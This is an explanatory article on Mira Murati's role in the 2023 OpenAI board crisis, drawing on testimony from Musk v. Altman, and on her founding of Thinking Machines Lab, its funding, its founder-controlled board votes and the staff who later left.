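# Mira Murati's departure from OpenAI and the founding of Thinking Machines Lab

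## Murati at OpenAI and her exit: announcements and sworn testimony

Mira Murati is an Albanian-American engineer and executive. From May 2022 to September 2024, she was chief technology officer of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. She was also its interim chief executive for three days in November 2023, after the directors dismissed Sam Altman. In February 2025, she launched a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, with a team largely from OpenAI.

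Her resignation drew a lot of attention. She had managed the people who built and tested OpenAI's models, two senior research managers resigned the same day, and the company was raising as much as $7 billion. Her part in Altman's dismissal the year before was also still unclear, though witnesses have since partly explained it under oath.

Murati comes from Vlorë, Albania, and has a mechanical engineering degree from Dartmouth College. She worked as a product manager on Tesla's Model X and then at Leap Motion, an augmented-reality start-up, before joining OpenAI in 2018 as vice president of applied AI and partnerships. As chief technology officer, she oversaw the research, product and safety teams and led work on ChatGPT, the image generator DALL-E, the programming model Codex and the video generator Sora. She also became a public face of the company. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) recounted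 in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* that Murati, rather than Altman, presented GPT-4o when OpenAI launched the model by webcast in May 2024.

A language model first learns to predict text in one very large training run. Post-training is the further work that turns it into a usable assistant with more helpful and safer answers. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen data to suit a particular use. A model is "open-weights" if its developer lets anyone download, run and alter its trained parameters (the "weights"), even if the training data and code stay private. OpenAI did not release the weights of its GPT-4 models while Murati worked there.

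### What Murati gave Sutskever and the directors

In 2023 a nonprofit still controlled OpenAI's business, and the nonprofit's directors (the OpenAI board) could dismiss the chief executive. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told a jury in May 2026 that directors oversee the people who run a nonprofit and may discharge a chief executive who isn't advancing its mission. The paper also reported the testimony of Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018 to 2023, who said the arrangement depended on management keeping the board informed. By 2023, she testified, the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." They therefore relied on information from other executives, most importantly Murati and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, who was himself a director.

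Most of what the public knows about this comes from one lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*, No. 4:24-cv-04722-YGR, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. Lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, under oath on 1 October 2025, and excerpts of his testimony became public that autumn.

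Murati's complaints about Altman were at least a year old by the time of the crisis. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes a document dated 30 September 2022, which Murati had apparently shared with Altman directly. She described "constant panic around our projects" and wrote that management kept moving staff between priorities. She also wrote that the company's most-cited goal was $100 million in revenue and that Altman didn't mind how it got there. She asked him to bring his concerns to her directly so that she wouldn't hear of them from others. Her complaints were about how Altman managed and hardly concerned safety.

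Helen Toner, another director, testified that the process began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Sutskever said in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam." After he talked with the three independent directors (Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo), one or all of them asked him for supporting screenshots. He responded with a 52-page memo. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent the memo only to the independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he worried that it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought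 Altman would find a way to make the discussions vanish if he learned of them.

Most or all of the screenshots, he testified, came from Murati. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy then took him through the memo page by page:

- Sutskever had written that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman once ran, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another OpenAI executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap.
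- He had written that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Murati told him so, and he didn't check with Brockman.
- A section on "subtle retaliation" by Altman against Murati named Diane Yoon as present at their meetings. He didn't speak to Yoon.

Asked why not, he said that it hadn't occurred to him and that he had "fully believed" Murati. Looking back, he called secondhand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation."

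Much of Sutskever's memo against Altman repeats Murati's account, so the memo and her later testimony don't independently confirm each other. But Sutskever said from his own experience that Altman had told him and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. A screenshot is also at least a record of what somebody wrote, whoever passed it on.

Murati may have known how her material was used. Sutskever thought it "possible and likely" that he had shown her the finished memo, but had no definite memory of it. Nobody in the published testimony describes her asking for Altman's dismissal, but Toner said that Murati's own conversations with the directors were "a significant factor" in their decision.

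Murati described a smaller role for herself in her earlier public account. When the New York Times reported in March 2024 that she had taken concerns about Altman to the board, she replied that directors had asked her for feedback and that she had told them only what she had already told him. She said she had never supported the board's actions and that the newspaper's sources were former directors looking for a scapegoat. Her reply appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved in Sam Altman's firing* (2024). It may be true, but it omits the screenshots, and she wrote it while she still worked for Altman.

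### Five days in November 2023

On Thursday 16 November, Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive. Murati told staff that she learned of the decision 12 hours before the announcement. The other executives heard when everyone else did, and Kahn and colleagues reported that some of Altman's supporters thought she should have warned him.

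The board told Altman by video call on Friday 17 November that he was fired, and announced that he "was not consistently candid" with it, as *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023) reported that afternoon. Brockman lost his board seat in an eight-minute call and quit soon after. At a staff meeting that day, within a few hours of taking over as CEO, Murati said she would work with the other executives to get Altman back.

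Over the weekend, the executives told the directors that OpenAI would not survive without Altman. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. He also recalled a brief discussion that Saturday or Sunday about a merger in which the rival lab Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the idea went no further.

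Murati's text messages show her position from Sunday on. According to Field, she and Altman exchanged 78 messages in the 14 hours between early Sunday evening and Monday morning. When the board issued a statement standing by its decision, Murati wrote to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that she was not putting her name to it. At about half past two on Monday morning, Altman asked her for a hint, good or bad. "Directionally very bad," she wrote. "Sam this is very bad." (Fortune (2026) noted that the line became a popular internet joke during the trial.) She told him that the directors had explained their reasons to her, that they wanted a new chief executive that night, and that it would not be her. They had chosen Emmett Shear, formerly head of the streaming site Twitch. Altman also asked whether D'Angelo knew that she had rehired him, and she said yes, which implies that she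 had brought Altman back during her few days in charge.

*OpenAI implosion provides high drama* (Meyer, 2023) reported that Shear had replaced her by Monday 20 November. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them all. Murati's signature came first. She wrote to Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that they were "close to having the board resign" and that Sutskever had also signed. She also asked Nadella for a public statement of support, so that researchers wouldn't leave for Google DeepMind or Musk.

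Altman became chief executive again on Tuesday 21 November. Toner and two other directors left the board, and Murati went back to being chief technology officer.

Toner testified that Murati had been "remarkably passive" after Altman's dismissal, had shown no interest in telling her own team what she had told the directors, and was waiting to see how the wind blew when "she didn't realize that she was the wind." Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart." She also said the board had followed no process that anyone could trust. The messages confirm that she worked for Altman's return, but that doesn't rebut Toner's complaint that the board had relied on Murati's evidence and then found her on the other side. Murati's position under oath was roughly that Altman was deceptive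 but that sacking him overnight would wreck the company.

### What she said about trusting Altman

The jury in Oakland watched Murati's recorded deposition on 6 May 2026. Counsel asked whether, by the autumn of 2023, she had found Altman less than candid with her. After a very long pause, according to a reporter's notes quoted by Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, she said that he was "not always" truthful. She agreed that he had undermined her and had pitted executives against each other. Her worry, as she put it in testimony quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among* (2026) top executives, was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person." (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat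 With Musk* has Murati accusing Musk of "creating chaos." The other court reports have her talking about Altman, and that is surely right.)

Murati's most specific allegation concerned the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review risky models before release. According to Peters (2026), *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, she testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model did not need this review. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined as general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing." To be safe, she made sure the model went through the review. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said "No."

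Her "No" is an inference from two conversations, one with each man, and it depends on Kwon having been right about his own department's advice. Her account also conflicts with Toner's. Sutskever's memo had a section on what looks like the same episode, again with Murati's screenshots, and it concerned GPT-4 Turbo. Toner testified that GPT-4 Turbo came out in November 2023 without the safety board's review, and that Altman had told the directors it needed none, according to Local News Matters (2026). Either Murati or Toner is wrong about whether the review took place, or they had different versions or dates in mind. When Eddy asked Sutskever whether the model had gone through the review, he said he didn't know. Murati and Toner agree more closely about Altman's conduct, since both describe him claiming an exemption. Even so, Murati called her criticism of him "completely management related."

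Altman testified the following week. He called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson," The Mendocino Voice reported. He also told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. His testimony denied intent but did little to rebut the individual episodes. Brockman backed him, calling the board's actions "wrongly conceived, wrongly executed" in testimony noted in The Verge's *The blip* (2026). OpenAI could also cite an outside law firm's investigation, commissioned by a newly constituted board, which found a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board but nothing that required his removal. The company's broader defense was that Musk had sued to hurt a competitor to his own AI company, xAI.

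All of these witnesses had a stake in the dispute. Altman was a defendant, and Musk wanted him removed from his post. Toner and McCauley had a failed decision to defend. Murati by then ran a competitor to OpenAI, although her testimony that she had wanted Altman back did not serve that interest. Sutskever had argued for the dismissal but still owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. If anything, those interests should make his charges against Altman a little more believable and his concessions about the memo's thin sourcing a little less so.

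On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury did not rule on the merits, and no court has decided whether Altman lied to Murati.

### The exit of 25 September 2024

Murati stayed for ten months after Altman's return. On 25 September 2024 she announced on X that she was leaving to do her "own exploration." Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research who ran post-training, announced their resignations the same day. Zoph later joined Murati at Thinking Machines Lab.

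Altman wrote to staff, and then posted publicly, that the three had decided to leave "independently and amicably." He said the company had combined the announcements to allow "a smooth handover to the next generation of leadership," and conceded that such changes are not normally so abrupt. When Fortune (2024) asked OpenAI about Murati's departure, a spokesperson pointed to Altman's post. His account is possible, and it would explain why the three announced their departures on the same day without having planned to leave together. But he was describing other people's motives while seeking investment, and he had reason to want the departures to look calm.

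Altman immediately took temporary charge of the technical staff. Until then he had mostly handled fundraising, partnerships, government relations and public speaking, and had left technical work to others. OpenAI was also undergoing a larger restructuring, in which it planned to free its for-profit arm from the nonprofit's control and lift the cap on investors' earnings.

Reporters soon offered more complicated explanations. Kahn and colleagues spoke to current and former employees, who stayed anonymous for fear of breaching confidentiality terms and described a company that was rushing its releases. One source said the safety teams had nine days to assess GPT-4o before a launch date that OpenAI had picked to upstage Google, and worked 20 hours or more a day. They pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them before, but this time she said the date could not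 move. Many of the teams under her also thought that o1, a model built for multi-step reasoning, wasn't ready, but Altman overruled them and OpenAI released it on 12 September 2024. Zoph's post-training team was still refining o1 after its release, although that work would normally have been done beforehand. The GPT-4o story is hard to reconcile with accounts of Murati as the safety-minded executive whom Altman pushed aside, because she was the one who held to the launch date.

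OpenAI disputed much of this. It said it had followed a "deliberate and empirical safety process" for GPT-4o, and two members of its board's safety committee vouched for the o1 release. The reporters confirmed parts of the GPT-4o timeline with several sources, but the details about o1 and about the pleas to Murati each seem to come from one person.

The same article described two other strains on Murati. Until Brockman went on leave in August 2024, she had to calm teams upset that he joined projects uninvited and messaged people at all hours. Some staff also speculated that Altman considered her disloyal after November 2023, but their speculation is weak evidence of his view unless he or someone close to him confirms it.

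Murati was also far from the first to leave. Sutskever had left in May to found a company. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team with him, went to Anthropic and publicly criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. John Schulman, who like Sutskever was an OpenAI co-founder, followed Leike to Anthropic in August. By the reporters' count, nearly half of OpenAI's safety researchers had resigned within six months. Unlike Leike and some of the others who left, Murati did not state any objections publicly. Her spokesperson denied that stress, burnout or management trouble had played any part, and said that "coming off big wins" she felt it was the right time to step away.

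No public evidence settles her motive. The closest is her testimony that the problems with Altman continued after he returned. As Robertson and colleagues summarize it, she said he put off decisions or avoided controversial ones, and told people what they wanted to hear. So she still had a grievance in 2024, whatever her spokesperson said, but in the published accounts of her testimony she does not give it as her reason for leaving. Dupré attributes her departure, among others, to Altman's return but offers no evidence for the link. Murati launched Thinking Machines Lab less than five months after she resigned, which is as consistent with a period of exploration as with having decided to start a company before she left.

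## Founding team, funding and voting control: company statements and reported deals

Murati announced Thinking Machines Lab in a blog post on 18 February 2025. The lab planned to train its own multimodal models, which handle images and other media as well as text, and to make them easy for customers to adapt. It had no product yet, so its staff was the main thing it could show investors.

Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI tech chief launches AI startup, hires staff from ChatGPT maker* put the team at about 30 people, roughly two-thirds of them from OpenAI. Goldman (2025), in *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati finally unveils her Thinking Machines Lab startup*, counted 29 employees, of whom "at least seven" had worked at OpenAI. Goldman's seven is a minimum, because she names seven former OpenAI people besides Murati. Reuters' estimate is probably better, since two-thirds of 29 is about 19, close to the 20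 colleagues who followed Murati according to a later count in The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*.

The others came from Meta, Google DeepMind, the chatbot company Character.AI and the French developer Mistral. Thinking Machines Lab credited its staff with work on ChatGPT, on Mistral's open-weights models and on PyTorch, a popular open-source tool for building neural networks.

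Lightspeed's *Thinking Machines*, a page by one of the lab's first investors, lists six co-founders:

- Mira Murati, chief executive.
- Barret Zoph, chief technology officer, formerly head of post-training at OpenAI.
- John Schulman, chief scientist, the OpenAI co-founder who had moved to Anthropic. He had gone there to "focus on AI alignment" (making AI systems act on human values), and left after five months.
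- Lilian Weng, a former vice president at OpenAI.
- Andrew Tulloch, who had worked at both Meta and OpenAI, according to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*.
- Luke Metz, a former research scientist at OpenAI, whom TBPN Digest's *Mira Murati launches Thinking Machines Lab with stacked OpenAI alumni team* (2025) calls a co-creator of ChatGPT.

All six had worked at OpenAI, but not all of them came directly from there. Schulman, the best-known researcher among them, came from Anthropic.

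By April 2025 the lab also had two well-known advisers, according to Fortune's *The oxymoron of Mira Murati’s reported $2 billion seed round* (2025): Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, and Alec Radford, a former lead researcher there.

### What public benefit corporation status requires

Thinking Machines Lab is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' returns. American start-ups that raise venture capital usually incorporate in Delaware, where the law requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation. That named benefit is the company's legal purpose, and it may be broader or narrower than the mission in a blog post.

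The statute does not set weights for the interests that directors must balance. A director meets the balancing duty if the decision is informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved it. The company must report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report. In a private company, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and members of the public can't sue.

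Public benefit corporation status therefore permits directors to give up profit for the public purpose, but rarely requires them to. It doesn't by itself oblige a lab to publish research, release model weights or delay a risky model. It differs from OpenAI's arrangement in 2023, when a nonprofit's directors controlled the business. Shareholders normally elect the directors of a public benefit corporation, so how directors use their discretion depends largely on who holds the votes.

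### The money, from the seed round to November 2026

Reporters wrote in October 2024 that Murati was in talks to raise more than $100 million. TBPN Digest treated that money as already raised when the lab launched, but SiliconANGLE's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati launches Thinking Machines Lab* (2025) noted that the lab's launch post did not address the funding reports.

Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported on 23 June, citing unnamed people, that the lab had raised close to $2 billion. In July, Murati confirmed on X that it had raised $2 billion, twenty times the earlier sum, with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as lead investor. Malik, in *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's AI Startup Raises $2B Seed Funding Round*, also lists Nvidia, Accel, ServiceNow, Cisco, AMD and Jane Street among the investors. This was a seed round,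 a start-up's first large investment. Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $1 billion in its seed round the year before.

Murati announced the $2 billion investment, but the valuation comes from press reports. Bloomberg reported $10 billion, the company's value before the investment (pre-money), while Reuters reported $12 billion, which includes the investment (post-money), so the two figures are consistent. The new investors would together have bought 2/12 of the company, or 16.7%.

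Sacra's *Thinking Machines* lists the government of Albania, where Murati was born, among the seed investors. Albania had to amend its 2025 budget to invest $10 million. At a $12 billion valuation, that bought roughly 0.08% of the lab, far too little for Albania to sue over the lab's public purpose without other shareholders under rules like Delaware's.

The lab was soon discussing a much larger round. According to PYMNTS's *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $1 Billion at $40 Billion Valuation*, the talks involved a valuation as high as $60 billion by November 2025. In January 2026, The Decoder reported that the lab was seeking $50 billion and that investors had become uneasy after five employees left in one week. Those talks failed, and Forkast linked the failure to three co-founders returning to OpenAI. However, only two of the three co-founders who had left by then went to OpenAI, and the third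 went to Meta. The departures may well have hurt the talks, though no investor has said so on the record.

On 10 March 2026 Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced that Nvidia, already an investor, had made "a significant investment" and that the two companies would deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's forthcoming Vera Rubin systems over several years, starting in early 2027. Hardware that draws one gigawatt uses roughly as much electricity as 750,000 homes, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia to Invest in Thinking Machines Lab and Supply AI Chips* (2026).

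The companies announced the investment but not its size, its effect on the lab's valuation or the price of the hardware. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia makes ‘significant’ investment in Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines* (2026) attributed to the companies a statement that the lab would buy "billions of dollars' worth" of equipment, but their announcement contains no such figure. Nvidia is now both a shareholder and a major supplier, so some of the money it invests may come back to it as payment for chips. Its investment is therefore weaker evidence of the lab's worth than the same sum from an investor that doesn't also sell to the lab.

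In September 2026 the press reported two different amounts for a new raise under discussion. On 3 September The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* put the raise at $1 billion or more, at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion, with Accel in talks to lead. The Information then revised the amount to between $5 billion and $6 billion, with Nvidia supplying about half. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, traced how other outlets kept repeating the first number. Dina also reported that the detail came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had told its own investors about the talks. As a shareholder in the lab, Andreessen Horowitz should know the terms, but it also gains when people believe that its stake has more than tripled in value. Forkast added that it was unclear whether Nvidia's money was part of the total or on top of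 it.

The latest reports date from early November. DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元*, a short Chinese notice, says the lab announced on 5 November that it had opened a round to raise $5 billion at a $40 billion pre-money valuation. The headline implies that the lab had already raised the money, and a disclaimer says an AI model wrote the notice. On 6 November, Стаценко (2026), in the Russian business report *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, described the lab as still preparing to raise the sum. Sacra's profile covers a model the lab released on 5 November but still lists only $2 billion in total funding, although that figure also omits Nvidia's undisclosed investment in March.

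None of the lab, Accel or Nvidia has confirmed that this round has closed, so the $5 billion is best treated as under discussion.

If the round closes on those terms, the post-money valuation will be $45 billion and the new investors will own 11.1% of the company for their $5 billion. If Nvidia supplies half the money, it will get about 5.6%, in addition to any stake it holds from 2025 and March 2026. Every existing stake would shrink by a ninth. The pre-money valuation of $40 billion would be more than three times the post-money valuation of July 2025, but a fifth below the $50 billion that the lab was seeking in January.

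### Who can outvote whom

If the voting terms that reporters described in spring 2025 are still in force, a stake of that size would give an investor very little say in how Thinking Machines Lab is run, less than it usually would at other companies.

Potential investors in the seed round received documents that gave Murati a board vote equal to all the other directors' votes combined, plus one, as The Information reported. With four other directors, she would have five votes out of nine. With ten, she would have 11 out of 21. Investors could never outvote her by adding seats, because each new director would also add one to her total. (Delaware law allows this: a company's certificate can give one director more votes than another.)

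In a follow-up, The Information described the arrangement as essentially a full veto over matters such as acquisition offers and the firing and pay of executives. The formula in the documents goes further than a veto, because it would let her pass a motion that every other director opposed as well as block decisions.

Garfinkle (2025), in *The new extreme in ‘founder friendly’ deals*, citing The Information, wrote that the founding team would also hold shares with 100 times the votes of standard ones. This matters because shareholders elect the board, so a founder with a dominant board vote could still lose the seat if investors controlled the election.

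In a hypothetical company with 100 shares, if the founders' 10 shares carried 1,000 votes and the other 90 shares carried 90, the founders would have about 92% of the votes. They would keep a majority as long as they owned more than 1/101 of the shares, or just under 1%. With the founders at 10%, investors who owned 11.1% of the shares would have about 1% of the votes. The founders' actual holdings are not public.

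Those votes belong to the founding team as a group, and three of the six co-founders had left by January 2026. Founders' shares often lose their extra votes when the holder leaves or sells, but nobody has published the lab's rules on this. If the departing co-founders lost their extra votes, Murati's share of the votes probably rose.

The reported board terms come from documents describing an offer to investors before the round closed. The signed agreement could differ, and no one has published it. Thinking Machines Lab declined to comment to Garfinkle, and Andreessen Horowitz did not respond.

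Garfinkle collected several investors' views of the board vote. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures called it "a governance innovation." He said investors gain board seats as a company raises more rounds, until they outnumber the founders and independent directors, and this provision prevents that. Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures said investors might accept it because, if the lab failed, a company like Microsoft would probably still pay a billion or two to hire the team. Investors could therefore expect their money back, and they would own a stake in what might become "the next Meta, the next Google." Justin Stevens of Overlap Holdings said such terms sometimes only put in writing the control a founder already has.

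None of them mentioned the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman overnight. The directors of Murati's company could not dismiss her without her vote, but there is no public evidence that she asked for the terms because of Altman's dismissal.

Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures argued against these terms. He told Garfinkle that if one founder can win every vote, the other directors have no effective role in decisions such as when to sell the company, which "invalidates the core function of the board." He expected few investors to agree to such terms. The Information suggested they might be spreading, since Sands had seen a similar setup at a defense start-up within the previous month. The Financial Times's Robin Wigglesworth, quoted by Future Nexus, more harshly criticized investors who would give $2 billion to a founder with no disclosed product, financials or strategy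 and "bake in zero control."

Okike's objection is stronger for a lab with a public purpose. The board of a public benefit corporation does the balancing that the law requires, and Murati would decide every contested vote on that board. In 2023 she and Sutskever could take complaints about their chief executive to directors who had the power to act on them, whereas directors who received similar complaints about Murati could only advise her. The remaining checks would come from outside the board. Shareholders could sue, staff could threaten to quit, as more than 750 did at OpenAI, and investors could refuse to put in more money. Murati herself argued in June 2026 that AI has too few structural checks, according to *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026).

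The need for more money may be the most effective of these. Garfinkle noted that founders have to keep earning such provisions, because investors in later rounds can demand more conventional ones if a company performs poorly. Investors could make that demand while the lab is seeking another $5 billion, but it is not publicly known whether Accel or Nvidia has asked Murati to give up any votes.

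## Staff who left, and the disputed dismissal of Barret Zoph: competing accounts

Murati's voting control protects her from the lab's investors but doesn't stop staff from leaving. By the end of July 2026, four of the six co-founders had left, along with at least ten other members of the founding team. Most of those whose destinations are known went to Meta or OpenAI. Murati and OpenAI gave different accounts of how Barret Zoph came to leave.

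### The departures, October 2025 to July 2026

Andrew Tulloch, the lab's chief architect, was the first co-founder to leave. He joined Meta in October 2025 with a package reportedly worth $1.5 billion over six years, according to The Next Web (2026). The same article says that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had reportedly offered about $1 billion for the whole lab, and began recruiting its founders one by one after the lab refused. That offer is hard to reconcile with the seed round's $10 billion pre-money valuation, so it may have come earlier, or the figure may be wrong.

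The lab lost five people in one week in January 2026. On Wednesday 14 January, OpenAI announced that it had rehired Zoph, the lab's chief technology officer, along with his fellow co-founder Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team. Reports on Thursday named two more departing researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) said that Guy was going to OpenAI but gave no destination for O'Connell. The Decoder also reported that four of the five were going to OpenAI.

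Meta then hired several more. Christian Gibson and Noah Shpak, both founding members, moved there in late February, according to Inshorts' *2 founding members of Mira Murati's AI startup join Meta*. Joshua Gross, a founding engineer who had built Tinker, the lab's paid fine-tuning service, joined Meta Superintelligence Labs in March. By 21 April, The Next Web counted five founding members whom Meta had hired, including Tulloch. Business Insider counted seven, perhaps on a different date or with a wider definition of "founding member."

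Lilian Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave. On 27 July 2026, days after the lab released Inkling, the first model it had trained itself, she published a farewell letter to her colleagues. She wrote that she had been ill more often in the past seven months than at any other time in her life, and that "consistent stress and workload" had pushed her "beyond what my health can sustain physically" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*). Her last day was 28 July, and OpenAI confirmed the next day that she was coming back.

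Weng's letter about exhaustion was mostly about the demands of her job as a co-founder, which may help explain her quick return to OpenAI. According to 爱范儿's *刚刚，北大校友翁荔官宣离职，AI 时代最好的对齐是照顾好自己* (2026), she had taken sick leave while the rest of the company was rushing to finish Inkling, and felt guilty about it. She considered a smaller role at the lab but decided she would feel she was failing at any job she couldn't give everything to. 虎嗅网's *翁荔因健康问题离职Thinking Machines Lab后次日重返OpenAI* (2026) reported that she also hoped not to be a co-founder in her next job. At OpenAI she leads a team that supports internal research, including work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to improve the methods that produce their successors. That job may still be demanding, but it does not involve running a company. Murati replied publicly that founding the lab with Weng had been precious and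 that she was glad Weng was putting her health first.

In January, Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move* (2026) stated that John Schulman was the only key founder still at the startup. Even excluding Murati, that was wrong at the time, because Weng stayed for another six months. It became true of the founders other than Murati when Weng left in late July. 虎嗅网 then counted two of the six co-founders remaining, who can only be Murati and Schulman.

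### What "a third of the team" counts

In November 2026, Стаценко reported that a third of the lab's team had left, some of them for Meta. The figure almost certainly comes from Business Insider, which reviewed LinkedIn profiles in May and found that 13 of the 42 founding team members (31%) had left.

The count therefore covers only the early staff. A person familiar with the matter told Business Insider that the lab employed more than 150 people by then, over four times as many as at launch, according to a summary by The American Bazaar. There is no public evidence that a lab of 150 lost about 50 people, though the November report could give that impression if read alone. The number of later hires who have left is unknown.

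The figure of 13 is also out of date. Business Insider made its count while Weng was still at the lab, and 虎嗅网 repeated the figure in late July, after she had left. Including her, at least 14 of the 42 have left, or a third. The "founding team" is a loose category, since the lab launched with only about 30 people and the 42 must include some who joined later.

The lab was also hiring, and many of its recruits came from Meta. The most senior was Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of PyTorch who left Meta in late 2025 after 11 years. He was already working at the lab when Murati named him chief technology officer in Zoph's place. Kenneth Li, a researcher with a Harvard doctorate, joined in 2026 after ten months at Meta. LinkedIn profiles suggest that the lab has hired more researchers from Meta than from any other employer. Meta was therefore losing researchers to the lab as well as hiring them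 away, though new staff can't simply replace people like Gross, who had built the lab's only product.

### How Zoph's employment ended

Five claims about Zoph's exit are in circulation, and they don't all have the same standing:

- The lab and Zoph "parted ways." Murati wrote this on X on 14 January, so it is on the record. Her wording leaves open who ended his employment and why.
- Murati told her staff that the lab had dismissed him for "unethical conduct." This comes from a report in the tech publication Core Memory, which Kahn and Goldman cited. Murati's public post contains no such allegation.
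- OpenAI's hiring of the three men had been "in the works for several weeks." Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's CEO of Applications, wrote this on X, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026) quoted it. It is on the record.
- Zoph told Murati on Monday 12 January that he was considering leaving, and she fired him on Wednesday. Simo wrote this in a memo to OpenAI's staff. Bloomberg reported the memo's contents, so the claim has a named author, but she did not make it publicly.
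- OpenAI does not share the lab's reported concerns about Zoph's ethics. Simo wrote this in the same memo.

These claims conflict less than the headlines suggested. "Parted ways" is a common euphemism for a dismissal, and both the Core Memory report and Simo's memo say the lab dismissed Zoph. The accounts differ mainly on the reason.

Simo's sequence of events suggests that Murati fired Zoph because he was about to leave. The two-day timing fits that explanation, but Murati could also have had genuine concerns about him that were unrelated to his plans. Simo probably knew what Zoph had told Murati only secondhand, most likely from Zoph. Simo's public post is also slightly hard to reconcile with the memo. If OpenAI had been arranging the move for weeks, Zoph was probably past "considering" it by that Monday, unless most of those weeks were spent recruiting Metz and Schoenholz.

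Simo's statement about not sharing the concerns does not deny the allegation. In the portion Bloomberg published, she does not say what OpenAI knew about it or whether anyone there had looked into it. OpenAI had just hired Zoph for a senior job, which gave it a strong reason to dismiss the allegation. Murati also had a motive, because she was trying to raise money and losing a chief technology officer looks better if the company decided to remove him.

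Kahn and Goldman asked Zoph, OpenAI and the lab for comment, and none responded on the record. The evidence against Zoph is therefore a secondhand report of what his former employer told its staff. No court or published investigation has tested it, so the allegation remains unproven.

### Where they went next

At OpenAI, Zoph reported to Simo, and Metz and Schoenholz reported to Zoph. The company soon put him in charge of selling its AI to businesses. *Barret Zoph is out at OpenAI again after just five months* (Field, 2026) explains that the post was significant because OpenAI was preparing to go public and had promised to focus on its main sources of revenue. He left in June 2026. OpenAI confirmed the departure to Field, and Zoph posted a goodbye on the company's internal Slack channels but did not immediately respond to her. Neither Field nor Forlini (2026), in *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad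 Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*, gives a reason or names a new employer. Simo stepped down in early July.

Metz moved again in August, to Meta Superintelligence Labs, where he reports to Alexandr Wang, the head of Meta's AI work. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) attributes this to one unnamed source. Schoenholz is probably still at OpenAI, but the only evidence is the January announcement and the lack of any report that he has left.

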